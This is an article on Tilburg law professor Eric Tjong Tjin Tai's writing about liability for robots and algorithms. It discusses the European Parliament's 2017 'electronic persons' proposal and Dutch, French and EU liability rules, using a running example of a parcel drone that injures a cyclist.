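# Eric Tjong Tjin Tai on legal personality for robots and AI agents

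## The 2017 proposal for electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots and civil law, the law that governs disputes between private parties. Among many other requests, it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider whether the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" that owe compensation for the damage they cause. Eric Tjong Tjin Tai, professor of private law at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, has written since 2016 about who should pay when robots and algorithms do harm. Most of that work concerns ordinary liability law, and he discusses legal personality only in passing.

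### Paragraph 59(f) and its reasons

The request appears in paragraph 59(f) of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Paragraph 59 lists legal solutions for the Commission to examine when it assesses the impact of a future law on robots. Item (f) is a specific legal status for robots "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones could be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament also raised the possibility of electronic personality for robots that make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal with third parties independently, which would cover making contracts as well as causing accidents. It had physical machines in mind. Its proposed definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", so a program running on a distant server would fall outside it.

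Their reasons are in the recitals, the "whereas" clauses that precede the operative text. Members defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control, and treated it as a purely technological property that comes in degrees. They argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less one can regard it as a simple tool in the hands of its manufacturer, owner or user. Existing rules work where a court can trace the robot's act to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that learns from its own experience will sometimes act in ways nobody foresaw. Members concluded that once robots decide autonomously, the traditional rules no longer determine who must compensate the victim. They had a similar worry about contracts, because some machines already choose their counterparties, negotiate terms and conclude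 agreements.

Members drew more from this argument than it supports. It is a reason not to rely on fault alone, but making the robot itself owe compensation needs further argument. In the same recitals, members acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, meaning liable without proof that they did anything wrong. That kind of liability can apply even when the robot's behaviour was unforeseeable, and a victim who can find out who owns the robot knows whom to sue.

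The adopted wording is also more cautious than earlier versions. Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member in charge of the text, and her first version was the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016). Janssens (2018), in *A prospect of the future*, quotes a committee version of the recital on tools. That version states that the ordinary rules are insufficient, calls for new rules on how far a machine can itself be responsible for its acts, and describes the question of whether robots should have a legal status as "more and more urgent". In the adopted recital, members only ask whether the ordinary rules are sufficient, and they want to clarify the liability of "various actors" for what robots do. Elsewhere in the resolution, they wrote that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie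 with a human and not a robot.

Besides electronic personality, paragraph 59 contains more familiar devices, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Producers or owners would take out the insurance, as car owners do. The members thought the fund could pay where no insurance cover exists. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into the fund or jointly took out insurance might enjoy limited liability in return. The Commission was to decide between a general fund for all smart robots and separate funds for each category. Every robot would carry a registration number, and anyone dealing with it could look up the nature of its fund, the limits of the fund's liability for damage to property, and the names of the contributors.

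Together, these measures already resemble a company, because they combine a dedicated fund, backers with limited liability, and a public register where outsiders can check both. Item (f) would add that the robot owes the debt, rather than the people behind it. The value of that addition depends on whether there is money to pay the debt, and the insurance and the fund would provide that money with or without item (f).

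### What the vote did and did not do

The resolution did not create electronic persons or require anyone to create them. The Parliament acted under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it ask the Commission for a legislative proposal. As European Sources Online's *Parliament's right of legislative initiative* (2020) explains, the Commission may refuse but must give reasons.

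The annex to the resolution sets out the content the Parliament wanted in the law it requested, including registration, obligatory insurance and a supplementary fund, but not electronic persons. They appear only in paragraph 59, among the possibilities to explore. Mańko (2017), in *New laws needed for robots*, a short guide to the resolution for the Parliament's open days, covered strict liability, insurance and the fund but did not mention electronic persons.

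The wide majority is not good evidence of support for the idea either, because members were voting on a text that also dealt with drones, care robots, driverless cars and a new European agency. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) gives the result as 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an official summary of the file, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

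*Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Kalogeraki, 2017) summarises the debate held the day before. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who had written the industry committee's opinion, objected to both strict liability and electronic personality because she opposed shifting all responsibility "onto robots or manufacturers". Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, answered the call for new liability rules by pointing to EU safety legislation that already applied to robots. He added that the Commission was evaluating its product liability directive and consulting on autonomous systems.

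### Persons in law

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, which includes being able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Most legal systems recognize two kinds of person, according to Chesterman's *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020). Human beings are natural persons simply because they are human. Juridical persons are other entities, such as companies, to which the law grants certain rights and duties.

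Suppose three people each put €20,000 into a company that runs delivery vans. The company owns the vans, leases the garage and employs the drivers. If a van injures a cyclist through the company's carelessness, the cyclist can sue the company and collect from its assets without first working out which manager neglected the brakes. If those assets run out, the shareholders normally lose only the €20,000 they each invested, and the cyclist bears any remaining loss.

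Chesterman notes that people often use a company to shield investors, which is usually justified as a way to encourage investment and enterprise. Lawmakers have added safeguards. A company must generally show its limited liability in its name, with a term such as "Ltd", and in narrow circumstances courts will "pierce the veil" and hold the people behind the company liable.

In an interview that the European Parliament (2017) first published on 12 January 2017, Delvaux described a limited "e-personality" as similar to what companies have, at least where compensation was concerned. She added that "it is not for tomorrow".

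The comparison with companies is helpful up to a point, but a company has money because people put it there, and it acts through people, while a robot starts with neither. A judgment against an electronic person would be worthless to the victim unless the robot could own property and somebody had provided it with some. Chesterman considers a variant in which a central fund pays instead, and finds it closer to compulsory insurance, with the personality "a mere formality".

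None of this requires a view on whether robots matter morally. Zevenbergen, Finlayson and colleagues, in *Appropriateness and Feasibility of Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2018), describe legal personhood as something a legislature can grant at will, with or without moral grounds. Companies have it, and Chesterman gives the further examples of temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Enslaved people were historically denied it, although their moral standing was equal to anyone else's. On moral standing, which is a separate matter, Zevenbergen and colleagues trace one tradition, from Jeremy Bentham to Peter Singer, that bases it on the capacity to suffer, and another, in Immanuel Kant and Tom Regan, that bases it on intrinsic worth and the ability to reason about oneself.

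Paragraph 59(f) concerns liability. Its stated purpose is making good damage, and nothing in it depends on robots having feelings or interests. Delvaux told the plenary that there was no question of equating robots with humans, and in an interview with Leaders League, *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)*, she said that a robot "is and will remain a machine". When 162 experts criticized the resolution in an open letter in 2018, she replied, according to Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked for an analysis. The word "person" still invites confusion between liability and rights, but an argument that robots cannot suffer does not count against the compensation scheme, and a well-funded scheme would not be evidence that robots deserve rights.

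### Who pays under ordinary liability law

The need for electronic persons depends on what existing rules can do. Those rules offer several ways to claim compensation, and a victim may be able to use more than one.

Fault liability depends on the defendant having acted wrongfully, for example by taking too little care. A warehouse manager who keeps a robot running after its sensors have failed is at fault if it crushes a worker's foot as a result. Such a finding usually rests on a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others. The rule also applies to autonomous systems, meaning robots or programs that act without a human deciding each step. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018) points out that their users are already liable under national law for any fault they commit in operating the device. The difficulty arises when the robot injures the worker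 even though the manager did nothing wrong.

Strict liability doesn't require proof of personal fault, because it follows from a person's relation to the source of the harm. In many legal systems, the keeper of a dog that bites a visitor must pay even if the keeper trained the dog well and had no reason to expect trouble. Zevenbergen and colleagues suggest treating AI systems the same way, since animals also act on their own and their owners are still responsible for them. Under the strict rule for robots described in the Parliament's resolution, a victim would have to prove the damage and a causal link between it and the robot's harmful functioning.

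Product liability is a producer's liability for damage caused by a defect in its product. Under the European directive of 1985, which was in force when the Parliament voted, the victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the producer had been careless. Zevenbergen and colleagues give the example of a passenger injured by a defective self-driving car. In many jurisdictions the passenger can sue the manufacturer without showing whether the fault lay in the software or in a mechanical part. The manufacturer is far better placed to find out, and if the software was to blame, it can recover the money from the software developer. Product liability is less useful when a car works as designed and still causes an accident, because the car may not be defective.

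A liability gap is a case in which an autonomous system causes harm and existing law makes nobody pay, although someone arguably should. Zevenbergen and colleagues give the example of an investment program that loses its clients' savings. Product liability, as they described it in 2018, generally covered only physical injuries from physical products. If the firm that used the program had tested and supervised it properly, the clients cannot show fault either, and they bear the loss unless a contract or a strict liability rule helps them. People bear many losses for which nobody thinks they should be compensated, so anyone who alleges a gap has to argue that somebody should have paid.

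People sometimes call it a liability gap when it is only uncertain who is liable. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Janssens uses the accident to show how hard it is to assign liability, and asks whether it belongs to Uber, Volvo, the operator who was watching a screen instead of the road, or the car. With Uber, Volvo and the operator all possibly liable, the victim's family may find it hard, and perhaps expensive, to prove which of them is. That is a reason for clearer rules about which of them pays first, but it does not show that all of them would escape liability. Chesterman judges that such gaps "are often overstated".

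A gap in liability also differs from a gap in blame. The dog's keeper, for example, has to pay for the harm even though nobody blames the keeper. In a paper that combines engineering, ethics and law, McDermid, Morgan and Porter reserve the term "responsibility gap" for cases where the normal conditions for holding people morally responsible for a harm are missing.

### Tjong Tjin Tai's route to the subject

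Tjong Tjin Tai studied computer science in Delft, then philosophy and law at the University of Amsterdam, and worked as a systems analyst for six years before turning to legal practice, according to the notes on contributors in the volume that opens with Moerel and Prins's *Privacy voor de homo digitalis* (2016). From 1998 to 2007 he was an advocate at Pels Rijcken & Droogleever Fortuijn, specialising in litigation before the Dutch Supreme Court and in technology and intellectual property.

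Tjong Tjin Tai received his doctorate in March 2007. His thesis, *Zorgplichten en zorgethiek* ("Duties of care and the ethics of care"), dealt with the duty of care, a legal concept that underlies much of fault liability. The University of Amsterdam lists it as a philosophy doctorate, with a professor of private law as assistant supervisor. He joined Tilburg that year as a senior lecturer.

Tjong Tjin Tai has been professor of private law at Tilburg University since 2010, and his research subjects include liability for algorithms, property rights in data and smart contracts. He has also been a deputy judge at the Netherlands Commercial Court since 2020. He writes in his university profile that his early training may lead him to approach the law more from the outside, borrowing techniques from computing and philosophy when it suits him. His study of private law in a digital society appeared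 in the 2016 volume of reports for the Dutch lawyers' association, before the European Parliament voted on electronic persons.

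## Robots under existing Dutch liability law, 2016 to 2017

Tjong Tjin Tai's 2016 report to the Dutch lawyers' association, *Privaatrecht voor de homo digitalis* ("Private law for *homo digitalis*"), is mostly about data and only briefly covers programs that act on their own. It is still relevant to his view of robots because it shows how he thinks private law should deal with new technology in general.

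Tjong Tjin Tai starts from the premise that Dutch private law is generally open and flexible enough to absorb new phenomena with little effort. The legislature made rules where doubts arose, but in hindsight he thinks they added little to the general law. Courts could accept digital evidence without an amendment because Dutch law leaves the forms of evidence open. Electronic signatures got their own provisions mainly because the European legislature feared that differing national rules would hinder trade.

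He does find gaps in the law concerning data. One of his examples is a man who kept the only copies of his photographs on a social networking site. After a server upgrade the account was temporarily invisible, a helpdesk employee created a new one under the same name, and the old one was overwritten. The man's complaint is that he lost control of his files. Privacy law is little help to him, since he wanted other people to see the pictures.

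Tjong Tjin Tai would apply the rules on ownership of physical things by analogy to data and to "digital objects" such as domain names, items in online games and bitcoin. The Civil Code divides property into tangible things and property rights, and in his view these assets fit neither category. He would protect the data file, which embodies information much as a printed page embodies a poem, but would not let anyone own the information itself. He found support in *Beeldbrigade* (2012), in which the Dutch Supreme Court applied the rules on sale to standard software, partly because the buyer gets something individualised over which they have actual control. One objection is that data has no fixed shape or location. He concedes that it behaves like rubber or chewing gum, but replies that people can also split and mix oil, which the law still treats as property.

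All of this concerns objects of rights, which are things that persons own, sell and seize. A legal person is the owner or debtor. Recognising a program as an asset therefore does not enable it to owe compensation, so someone else must be liable for the harm it does.

He addresses that harm in a short section on liability, which he presents only as a sketch. In general, he expects the open standards of contract and tort law to be a sufficient basis. For assets that can act, such as bots (programs that carry out online tasks automatically), he suggests a possible analogy with product liability or the liability of people who possess animals or movable things. Some statutes might need amending. Product liability covered only movable things, so extending it to software and data would require legislation. The EU adopted such legislation for software in 2024.

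The report comes closest to the question of personality in a footnote about online accounts. Tjong Tjin Tai writes that, strictly speaking, every digital identity belongs to a real legal subject, because some individual created the account. A bot can also open an account and act from it, but a legal subject is then responsible for the bot. He gives no argument for this. It seems to describe existing law and is weak evidence of what he thought about electronic persons.

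### A sentence about enforcement

On page 248 of the report, Tjong Tjin Tai wrote that when the facts depart from the legal position for too long, and the law can therefore no longer be enforced, the law must eventually give way. A week after the European Parliament's vote, Van den Hoven van Genderen (2017) quoted this sentence in English in *Robot as a Legal Entity, Legal Dream or Nightmare?*, then immediately asked whether a society full of robots would benefit from giving them some degree of legal personality.

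In the original, the sentence belongs to a passage about enforcement. Tjong Tjin Tai argues that centuries of experience have shaped private law and largely removed principles that do not work in practice. In his view, the law should not grant rights that nobody can enforce, and the rights it does grant need remedies. His footnote to the sentence cites article 3:105 of the Civil Code, on acquiring property through long possession. If someone fences off a strip of a neighbour's garden and the neighbour does nothing for twenty years, the neighbour's claim to recover it normally expires, and the occupier becomes the owner even without good faith. In the next paragraph, he explains that enforcement has always relied on control over physical things and people, through measures such as seizure and detention. He then argues that digital assets are harder to get hold of.

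The English version loses some of this because it has "the right is unsustainable" where the Dutch refers to law that people can no longer enforce. A supporter of robot personality may borrow a general remark for a new purpose, but the argument then needs a further premise, that it has become unworkable to treat robots as objects and hold people liable for them. Article 3:105 doesn't supply that premise, because it determines which person owns the garden, not who or what can be a person. A firm that owns a robot is also no harder to sue than a firm that owns a van.

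### The operator's own care

In his slides *Aansprakelijkheid voor robots en algoritmes* ("Liability for robots and algorithms"), dated 12 May 2017, Tjong Tjin Tai starts from a diagram in which an algorithm stands between a human actor and an effect the human would normally produce directly. A court can consider whether the human was at fault in what they did or failed to do about the algorithm. It can also look at the human's relation to the algorithm and at the algorithm's undesirable "behaviour", which leads to strict liability. A journal article with the same title followed on 1 June 2017 and analysed Dutch law with comparative notes.

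Suppose a parcel firm's drone is flying autonomously when it comes down on a cycle path and hits a cyclist, whose medical costs and lost earnings amount to €40,000.

The cyclist can first sue the firm under article 6:162, the general Dutch rule on wrongful acts. The firm might reply that it did nothing and at most failed to prevent something. Dutch law is reluctant to hold people liable for pure omissions. Tjong Tjin Tai quotes a 1974 Supreme Court judgment under which a person who notices a danger they did not create must generally remove it, or warn others, only once they realise how serious it is. Special duties can arise from a relationship with the victim or the place. A firm that launches a drone is clearly not a bystander of this kind, whose position Tjong Tjin Tai distinguishes from carelessness in one's own conduct and from a duty of care for an object.

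The care owed depends on the danger created. Tjong Tjin Tai refers here to *Kelderluik*, the 1965 case in which a delivery man left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café and a customer fell in. Dutch courts have since weighed how likely people are to be inattentive, how likely and how serious an accident would be, and how burdensome the precautions are. The precautions he lists for robots are training the system, learning from tests, thinking through scenarios, adding sensors such as radar and infrared, limiting what the system can do, and providing a kill switch.

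If the firm never tested the drone in low sun, and a test would have shown that its camera mistakes a cycle path for a landing site in those conditions, the firm must pay the €40,000. The cyclist has to prove the carelessness, the damage and the link between them. That may be difficult when the firm holds the test records. Tjong Tjin Tai mentions presumptions of proof as one way for courts to adjust the rule. If the firm did test for low sun and took every other reasonable precaution, the claim fails.

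Tjong Tjin Tai also points out that a standard of care can become very demanding. In a 1983 road traffic case, the Supreme Court would not clear a driver of all blame for his driving, however understandable his reaction to a sudden emergency was. He calls this the standard of the "perfect driver". If a court expected the same perfection from drone operators, the firm would have few defences, even though the court would still call its liability fault-based.

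One objection he lists is that algorithms are autonomous and have no intentions, so what they do is not human conduct. This has little force against a claim under article 6:162. The cyclist's complaint is that people at the firm tested too little, so whether the drone intended anything is irrelevant. The objection would matter more if a court had to evaluate the drone's own behaviour, as it does under some of the strict liability rules.

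### Children, animals and defective things

Dutch law already holds some people liable for the behaviour of others who act on their own. Under article 6:169, parents and guardians are liable for what a child under fourteen does if the act would have been an attributable wrong but for the child's age. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that judges must assess the act as though an adult had done it. Tjong Tjin Tai depicts this as two overlapping standards, the care that an average child takes and the care that the law expects of an adult, with the parents' liability covering the difference.

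Article 6:179 on animals works in a similar way. The possessor, usually the owner, must pay for damage the animal does, unless they would have escaped liability even if they had controlled its behaviour. The Supreme Court justifies this liability by the unpredictable force of an animal's own energy. An ordinary trained dog takes less care than the law expects of a human being, and its possessor must pay for the damage that results.

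Under this reasoning, a court would ask whether a human pilot who flew into a cyclist in the same way would have acted wrongfully. The answer is almost certainly yes, so the firm would have to pay the €40,000 however carefully it had tested the drone. The cyclist would have to prove only the drone's behaviour and the resulting damage. But a drone is neither a child nor an animal, and the firm could fairly object that a court has no authority to rewrite either article. The comparison is more useful as a guide to the standard a robot should meet.

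That standard matters under article 6:173, which covers movable things known to be especially dangerous if they fail to meet the requirements one may set for them in the circumstances. If the danger materialises, the possessor is liable even without having known about the defect. The exception is when the possessor would not have been liable even if they had known of the danger when it arose, for instance because a bird broke a drone's rotor a second before the crash.

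Tjong Tjin Tai considers two standards that a robot might have to meet. It may be enough that the robot performs a limited task well, and he gives a drone as his example. Alternatively, the robot takes the place of a human actor and should avoid harming third parties, as the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories must. The choice could decide the cyclist's case. A drone that navigates exactly as its makers specified may meet the first standard even though it lands on someone. If the drone should not hit people whom a competent pilot would have avoided, the accident itself is strong evidence of a defect.

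In *Aansprakelijkheid, zelfrijdende auto's en andere zelfbesturende objecten*, Tjong Tjin Tai and Boesten (2016) had already examined the options open to victims of self-steering objects and argued that article 6:173 could, or at least should, apply to accidents with self-driving cars.

Two other paragraphs of the article, which he does not quote on the slides, also limit claims against the drone's possessor. Under the second paragraph, a cyclist injured by a defect that was already present when the producer put the drone on the market must generally claim from the producer instead. The third paragraph excludes animals, ships and aircraft. A flying drone is very probably an aircraft, so the cyclist would probably lose this claim, whereas someone injured by a delivery robot on wheels might win. It is hard to see why a victim's compensation should depend on whether the robot flies, but amending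 the third paragraph would remove the problem.

### The producer's defence and the French keeper

The cyclist can also bring a product liability claim against the drone's producer. Tjong Tjin Tai lists defects of manufacture, information and design. A cracked sensor would be a manufacturing defect, a manual without a warning about low sun an information defect, and software that confuses cycle paths with landing sites a design defect. If the cyclist proves that the drone had such a defect and that it caused the damage, the producer must pay the €40,000 unless it has a defence.

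He singles out the defence in article 6:185, under which a producer escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect when the product entered circulation. The standard is what anyone could have known, so the defence doesn't help a producer that failed to run an available test. It could defeat the claim if no known method would have revealed the kind of error the drone made. If the drone goes on learning after the sale, the producer may also argue that the defect arose only later.

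French law would treat the cyclist better. Under the old article 1384 of the French Civil Code, now article 1242, a person is liable for damage done by things in their keeping. Tjong Tjin Tai describes this as full strict liability, as though the keeper had held the thing in their own hand, provided that the thing was active and abnormal. A firm that operates its own drone would normally be its keeper. The cyclist would have to show that the drone played an active and abnormal part in the accident, which it surely did if it came down on a busy cycle path, but would not have to prove carelessness or a technical defect.

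Tjong Tjin Tai uses the French rule to interpret the Dutch requirement that a thing meet the standards one may set for it. On a "state-of-the-art" reading, those standards demand the utmost care in preventing defects. On a "keeper" reading, the possessor is liable for undesirable results once the thing has behaved actively and abnormally. In the hardest version of the example, where the firm was careful and nobody could have discovered the flaw, the cyclist bears the loss under the state-of-the-art reading, but the firm pays under the keeper reading. On the slides, he puts a question mark after both readings and does not choose between them.

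European law might favour the stricter reading. Tjong Tjin Tai cites the principle of effectiveness, under which people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice, and mentions competition law and the right to be forgotten as areas where it is relevant. He suggests, again tentatively, that an objective shortcoming might then be enough. This applies more readily to a case about a search engine that keeps showing results it should have removed than to one about an injured cyclist.

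### Open standards and their limits

Hijink (2019), in *Robots in de boardroom*, quotes Tjong Tjin Tai as concluding in the article that the Civil Code in itself contains the elements of an acceptable system of liability for robots and algorithms. Tjong Tjin Tai credited the relatively open standard of care and the absence of limits on the kinds of damage that qualify for compensation. The absence of such limits matters particularly for algorithms, because a faulty program often costs people money without injuring anyone, and some legal systems, including the German one, are more restrictive about purely financial loss.

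An open standard lets a judge reach a reasonable result, but the cyclist can't know in advance what that result will be. Hopman, in *Aansprakelijkheid voor schade veroorzaakt door een zelfrijdende auto*, rejects the view that the existing system gives judges enough room, and argues that current traffic and product liability law will not protect victims of self-driving cars well. The drone example gives that criticism some support. The cyclist has a good claim if the firm was careless or if the producer sold a drone with a discoverable defect. Otherwise, compensation depends on whether a court will demand near-perfect care or stretch a strict liability rule.

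Tjong Tjin Tai does not mention legal personality on the slides. Hijink, who writes about robots as company directors, cites the article on liability but relies on other scholars on whether robots should be legal persons. Dutch law allows a legal person to serve as an executive director, so a robot with legal personality could in principle be appointed. Hijink thinks liability for such a director is a technical legal problem that can be solved, and so not a reason for the legislature to refuse robots personality. If Tjong Tjin Tai was right in 2017, supporters of electronic persons can no longer argue that liability law is inadequate for robots, but someone who wants robots on company boards can still agree with everything he wrote.

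## The argument over personality, 2018 to 2022

In the years after the Parliament's vote, European private lawyers argued at length about electronic persons. During this period, Tjong Tjin Tai published two chapters on liability for robots and AI and a comment on legal technology. The published descriptions of these texts concern other questions, so they contain no argument of his for or against electronic persons. Other people made the arguments about assets, insurance and incentives, and his writing on liability fits some of them better than others.

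### Two chapters on liability

*Liability for (semi-)autonomous systems* (2018) is a chapter (pages 55 to 82) in a research handbook on data science and law that Tjong Tjin Tai edited with Vanessa Mak and Anna Berlee. According to its abstract, it is a comparative overview of liability for robots and algorithms. Its keywords are liability, robots, strict liability, negligence and algorithms. Personality is not on the list, but this is only weak evidence that the chapter leaves it out, since a 28-page survey could easily discuss electronic persons for a page without including them in the keywords.

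The second chapter, *Liability for AI Decision-Making* (2022), is on pages 116 to 131 of a Cambridge handbook on artificial intelligence. Tjong Tjin Tai's stated aim was to assess the current law and advance the discussion. Tilburg University lists the chapter as *Liability for AI-decisionmaking* (2022), with only "AI" and "liability" as keywords. Mark Fenwick and Stefan Wrbka wrote a chapter on legal personhood for the same handbook, so Tjong Tjin Tai had less reason to cover the subject.

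His later conclusions on liability are easier to establish, because he updated the 2018 chapter for a second edition. *Conclusions on data science and law* (Mak, Tjong Tjin Tai and Berlee, 2024) summarises the new version. He concludes that negligence, roughly the common-law counterpart of fault liability, provides a basis for liability for AI but has limited value. He considers it a policy question whether negligence is enough. He prefers rules for particular sectors to one regime for all AI, and suggests that the law might also distinguish commercial from private activity, and finished products from intermediate parts. He thinks the law may need strict liability for certain kinds of AI, product liability for algorithms, and compensation for at least some purely financial loss.

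This sounds less confident than his 2017 conclusion that the Dutch Civil Code already contains the elements of an acceptable system, but the two are compatible. The Dutch code has a strict liability rule for dangerous things and does not exclude financial loss, whereas a comparative survey also has to deal with legal systems that lack such a rule, exclude financial loss, or both.

None of these changes requires an AI system to be a legal person. His preference for sector-specific rules also fits poorly with a single status for all sophisticated robots. However, a legislature could grant personality one sector at a time, a possibility that the summary of his chapter does not mention.

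### Feeling pain and owing money

Tjong Tjin Tai's remark that looks most like an argument against legal personality for robots appears in *Law in between humans and technology* (English title, 2020), a comment he wrote for the 150th anniversary of the Dutch lawyers' association. He was responding to Berlee's report on how digital technology affects advocates, notaries and judges.

Prins (2020), in *Juristen & digitalisering*, quotes Tjong Tjin Tai as writing that, put simply, an algorithm must first be able to feel pain before it can administer justice (p. 189). His reasons are that algorithms don't know what it is to live in the world, that they cannot feel and share society's concerns, and that public indignation does not correct them as it may correct a judge (p. 188).

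Tjong Tjin Tai was open to using computers in the law. Prins reports that he wanted people to stay in control, with technology supporting them (p. 197), and that he warned against underestimating what will become technically possible in the long run (p. 194). Henry Prakken, who studies AI and law, replied to him at the association's congress. In *Commentaar op Eric Tjong Tjin Tai, Recht tussen mens en techniek (preadvies)*, Prakken (2021) writes that Tjong Tjin Tai suggested computers might initially take certain decisions, with human lawyers able to pull an emergency brake.

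Tjong Tjin Tai also expected future systems to draft judgments from statistical patterns in earlier cases, and thought such drafts would have no legal authority. Prakken agreed, and imagined a court that jails one offender but not another because they live in different districts of The Hague. The pattern in past sentencing might be accurate, but it would not be a legal reason for the difference.

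The 2020 comment is about judging, so it is not evidence of what Tjong Tjin Tai thinks about electronic persons. Like an algorithm, a company feels no pain, but it can still owe an injured cyclist €40,000. Someone could consistently hold that no algorithm should be a judge and that some robots should be able to owe debts.

### A drone with €10,000

Suppose the law made the parcel firm's drone an electronic person, and the firm gave it €10,000. The cyclist could win a judgment against the drone for the full €40,000 but collect only €10,000, leaving €30,000 unpaid unless someone else was also liable.

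If the firm remains liable for the whole amount, the cyclist can sue it as before, and the drone's personality adds very little. If the drone's liability replaces the firm's, the cyclist loses €30,000 whenever a solvent firm would have had to pay in full. The cyclist does better only where the firm was careful, the flaw was undiscoverable and nobody pays under current law, because a strictly liable drone would then pay €10,000. But that gain comes from strict liability, which would give the cyclist a claim for €40,000 if it were imposed on the firm instead.

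Professor Mik argues in the Chinese University Bulletin's *Bulletin No. 1, 2021* that a machine has no money of its own, so the owner should take out extra insurance instead. Vellinga (2023), in *Challenges posed by autonomous systems to liability regimes*, finds that legal personhood has shortcomings as a way of compensating victims. She says the same of fault liability, so her criticism doesn't support requiring the cyclist to prove carelessness.

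Supporters of electronic persons could reply that the drone should carry insurance for the missing €30,000, but this seems to have no advantage over requiring the firm to insure, as the law already requires of car owners. The firm would have to pay the drone's premiums in any case, and could pass them on to its customers. If the legislature also gave the cyclist a direct claim against the firm's insurer, the cyclist would receive the same sum from the same insurer.

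Gerhard Wagner, a German professor of private law, objected on Oxford Law Blogs in 2018 that treating robots as electronic persons would let the people behind them leave others to bear the costs of accidents.

In an invented example, a better camera costs the parcel firm €1,000 and reduces the chance of a €40,000 accident over the drone's life from 5% to 1%. The expected harm falls from €2,000 to €400, so the camera is worth buying. But if the firm can lose only the €10,000 it put into the drone, its own expected loss falls from €500 to €100. The firm would spend €1,000 to save €400, so if it cares only about profit, it won't buy the camera. The prospect of bankruptcy won't make the drone buy it either.

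Compulsory insurance for the full €40,000 could restore the incentive if insurers charged less for drones with the better camera. Insurers would need to know how much the camera reduces the risk, regardless of whether the firm or the drone held the policy.

Tjong Tjin Tai's approach is close to Wagner's in one respect, since the precautions on his 2017 slides, such as testing and a kill switch, are ones a firm skimps on when somebody else bears the loss. But he does not make the incentive argument there, and he and Wagner may differ on how much the law should demand. Wagner warns against measuring every device by the best algorithm available, because manufacturers with less than optimal algorithms would then bear the full costs of the accidents their products caused. He doubts that fair competition could survive this. Tjong Tjin Tai was willing to consider a standard of near-perfect care,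 but he took it from a case about a driver and might not apply it to every manufacturer.

### One defendant instead of four

The best argument for a funded electronic person is that several firms may have contributed to the harm. Wagner concedes part of this argument and accepts that an electronic person could give victims a single party to claim against when hardware and software come from separate suppliers.

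Suppose one company built the drone's airframe, another wrote the flight software and a third supplied the maps, while the parcel firm trained the system on its own routes. After the accident, each blames the others. The cyclist might have to spend a good part of €40,000 on technical experts to find out who is right. If all four had paid into a fund belonging to the drone, the cyclist could sue the drone and collect from the fund, and the companies could argue about their shares afterwards. A policy covering only the parcel firm's own liability would not guarantee payment in this way, because the insurer could blame the software company.

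In November 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission on liability and new technologies instead proposed joint and several liability for firms that cooperate in providing the parts of one "commercial and technological unit". This would apply when the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but not which part. The cyclist could then collect the entire €40,000 from whichever firm was easiest to sue. The group also recommended strict liability for operators of risky technology in public spaces. Under that rule, the parcel firm would pay first and recover what it could from its suppliers.

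Either rule gives the cyclist a single defendant without creating a new kind of person. A fund would still be better if the parcel firm had gone bankrupt and the flight software was free code written by volunteers, because the money would already be set aside. But the drone does not have to own the fund, since the companies could pay into an ordinary foundation with human directors, or the state could run a guarantee fund like those that compensate victims of uninsured drivers.

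Tjong Tjin Tai's position on pooled funds is unknown. He suggested that finished products and intermediate parts might have separate liability regimes, which shows that he had supply chains in mind, but separate regimes could mean the cyclist has to search longer for the right defendant.

### Programs that make contracts

The case for giving machines some legal status is better for contracts, because people choose to make them, whereas the cyclist did not choose to have anything to do with the drone.

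Suppose the parcel firm's purchasing program orders batteries from a supplier's sales program, on terms that nobody at either company has seen. Traditionally, the program is a tool and its order is the firm's own declaration. Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, argued in 2018 that this becomes a fiction once the program makes the decision itself. He would give software agents partial legal capacity, enough to represent the firm and bind it to the contract, but not to own anything. If it caused harm through a wrongful decision, the firm would be liable much as an employer is for an employee.

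Teubner's proposal avoids the problem of the drone with €10,000 because the debt stays with the firm. On accidents, it is also close to the rules on animals and children that Tjong Tjin Tai discussed in 2017, under which a court assesses the behaviour of the animal or child and makes someone else pay. But Teubner, unlike Tjong Tjin Tai, thinks the program needs some legal capacity before the law can treat its decision as wrongful. Dutch courts already assess a dog's behaviour without granting the dog any capacity, which favours Tjong Tjin Tai's approach to accidents. The comparison helps less with contracts, because dogs don't make them, and his 2016 footnote assigns responsibility for a bot to a legal subject without explaining how the bot's order binds that subject.

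Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher in Turin, thinks people confuse legal agency with legal personhood. The law could treat a robot as a person, as an agent that acts with legal effect for someone else, or as a source of liability for others. He rejects full personhood for the foreseeable future, but wants legislators to consider new forms of agency in contracts and business, particularly where responsibility is spread among many parties.

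One of his models is the Roman *peculium*. A slave was not a person in Roman law but could trade with a fund the master had set aside, and the master normally owed the slave's trading partners no more than the fund contained. A modern purchasing program could have a similar fund. The limit is reasonable for the battery supplier, who can look up the amount and refuse a larger order. The cyclist can do neither, so a limit that is fair in contract law can be unfair in accident law. The 2017 resolution covered both kinds of liability under one heading.

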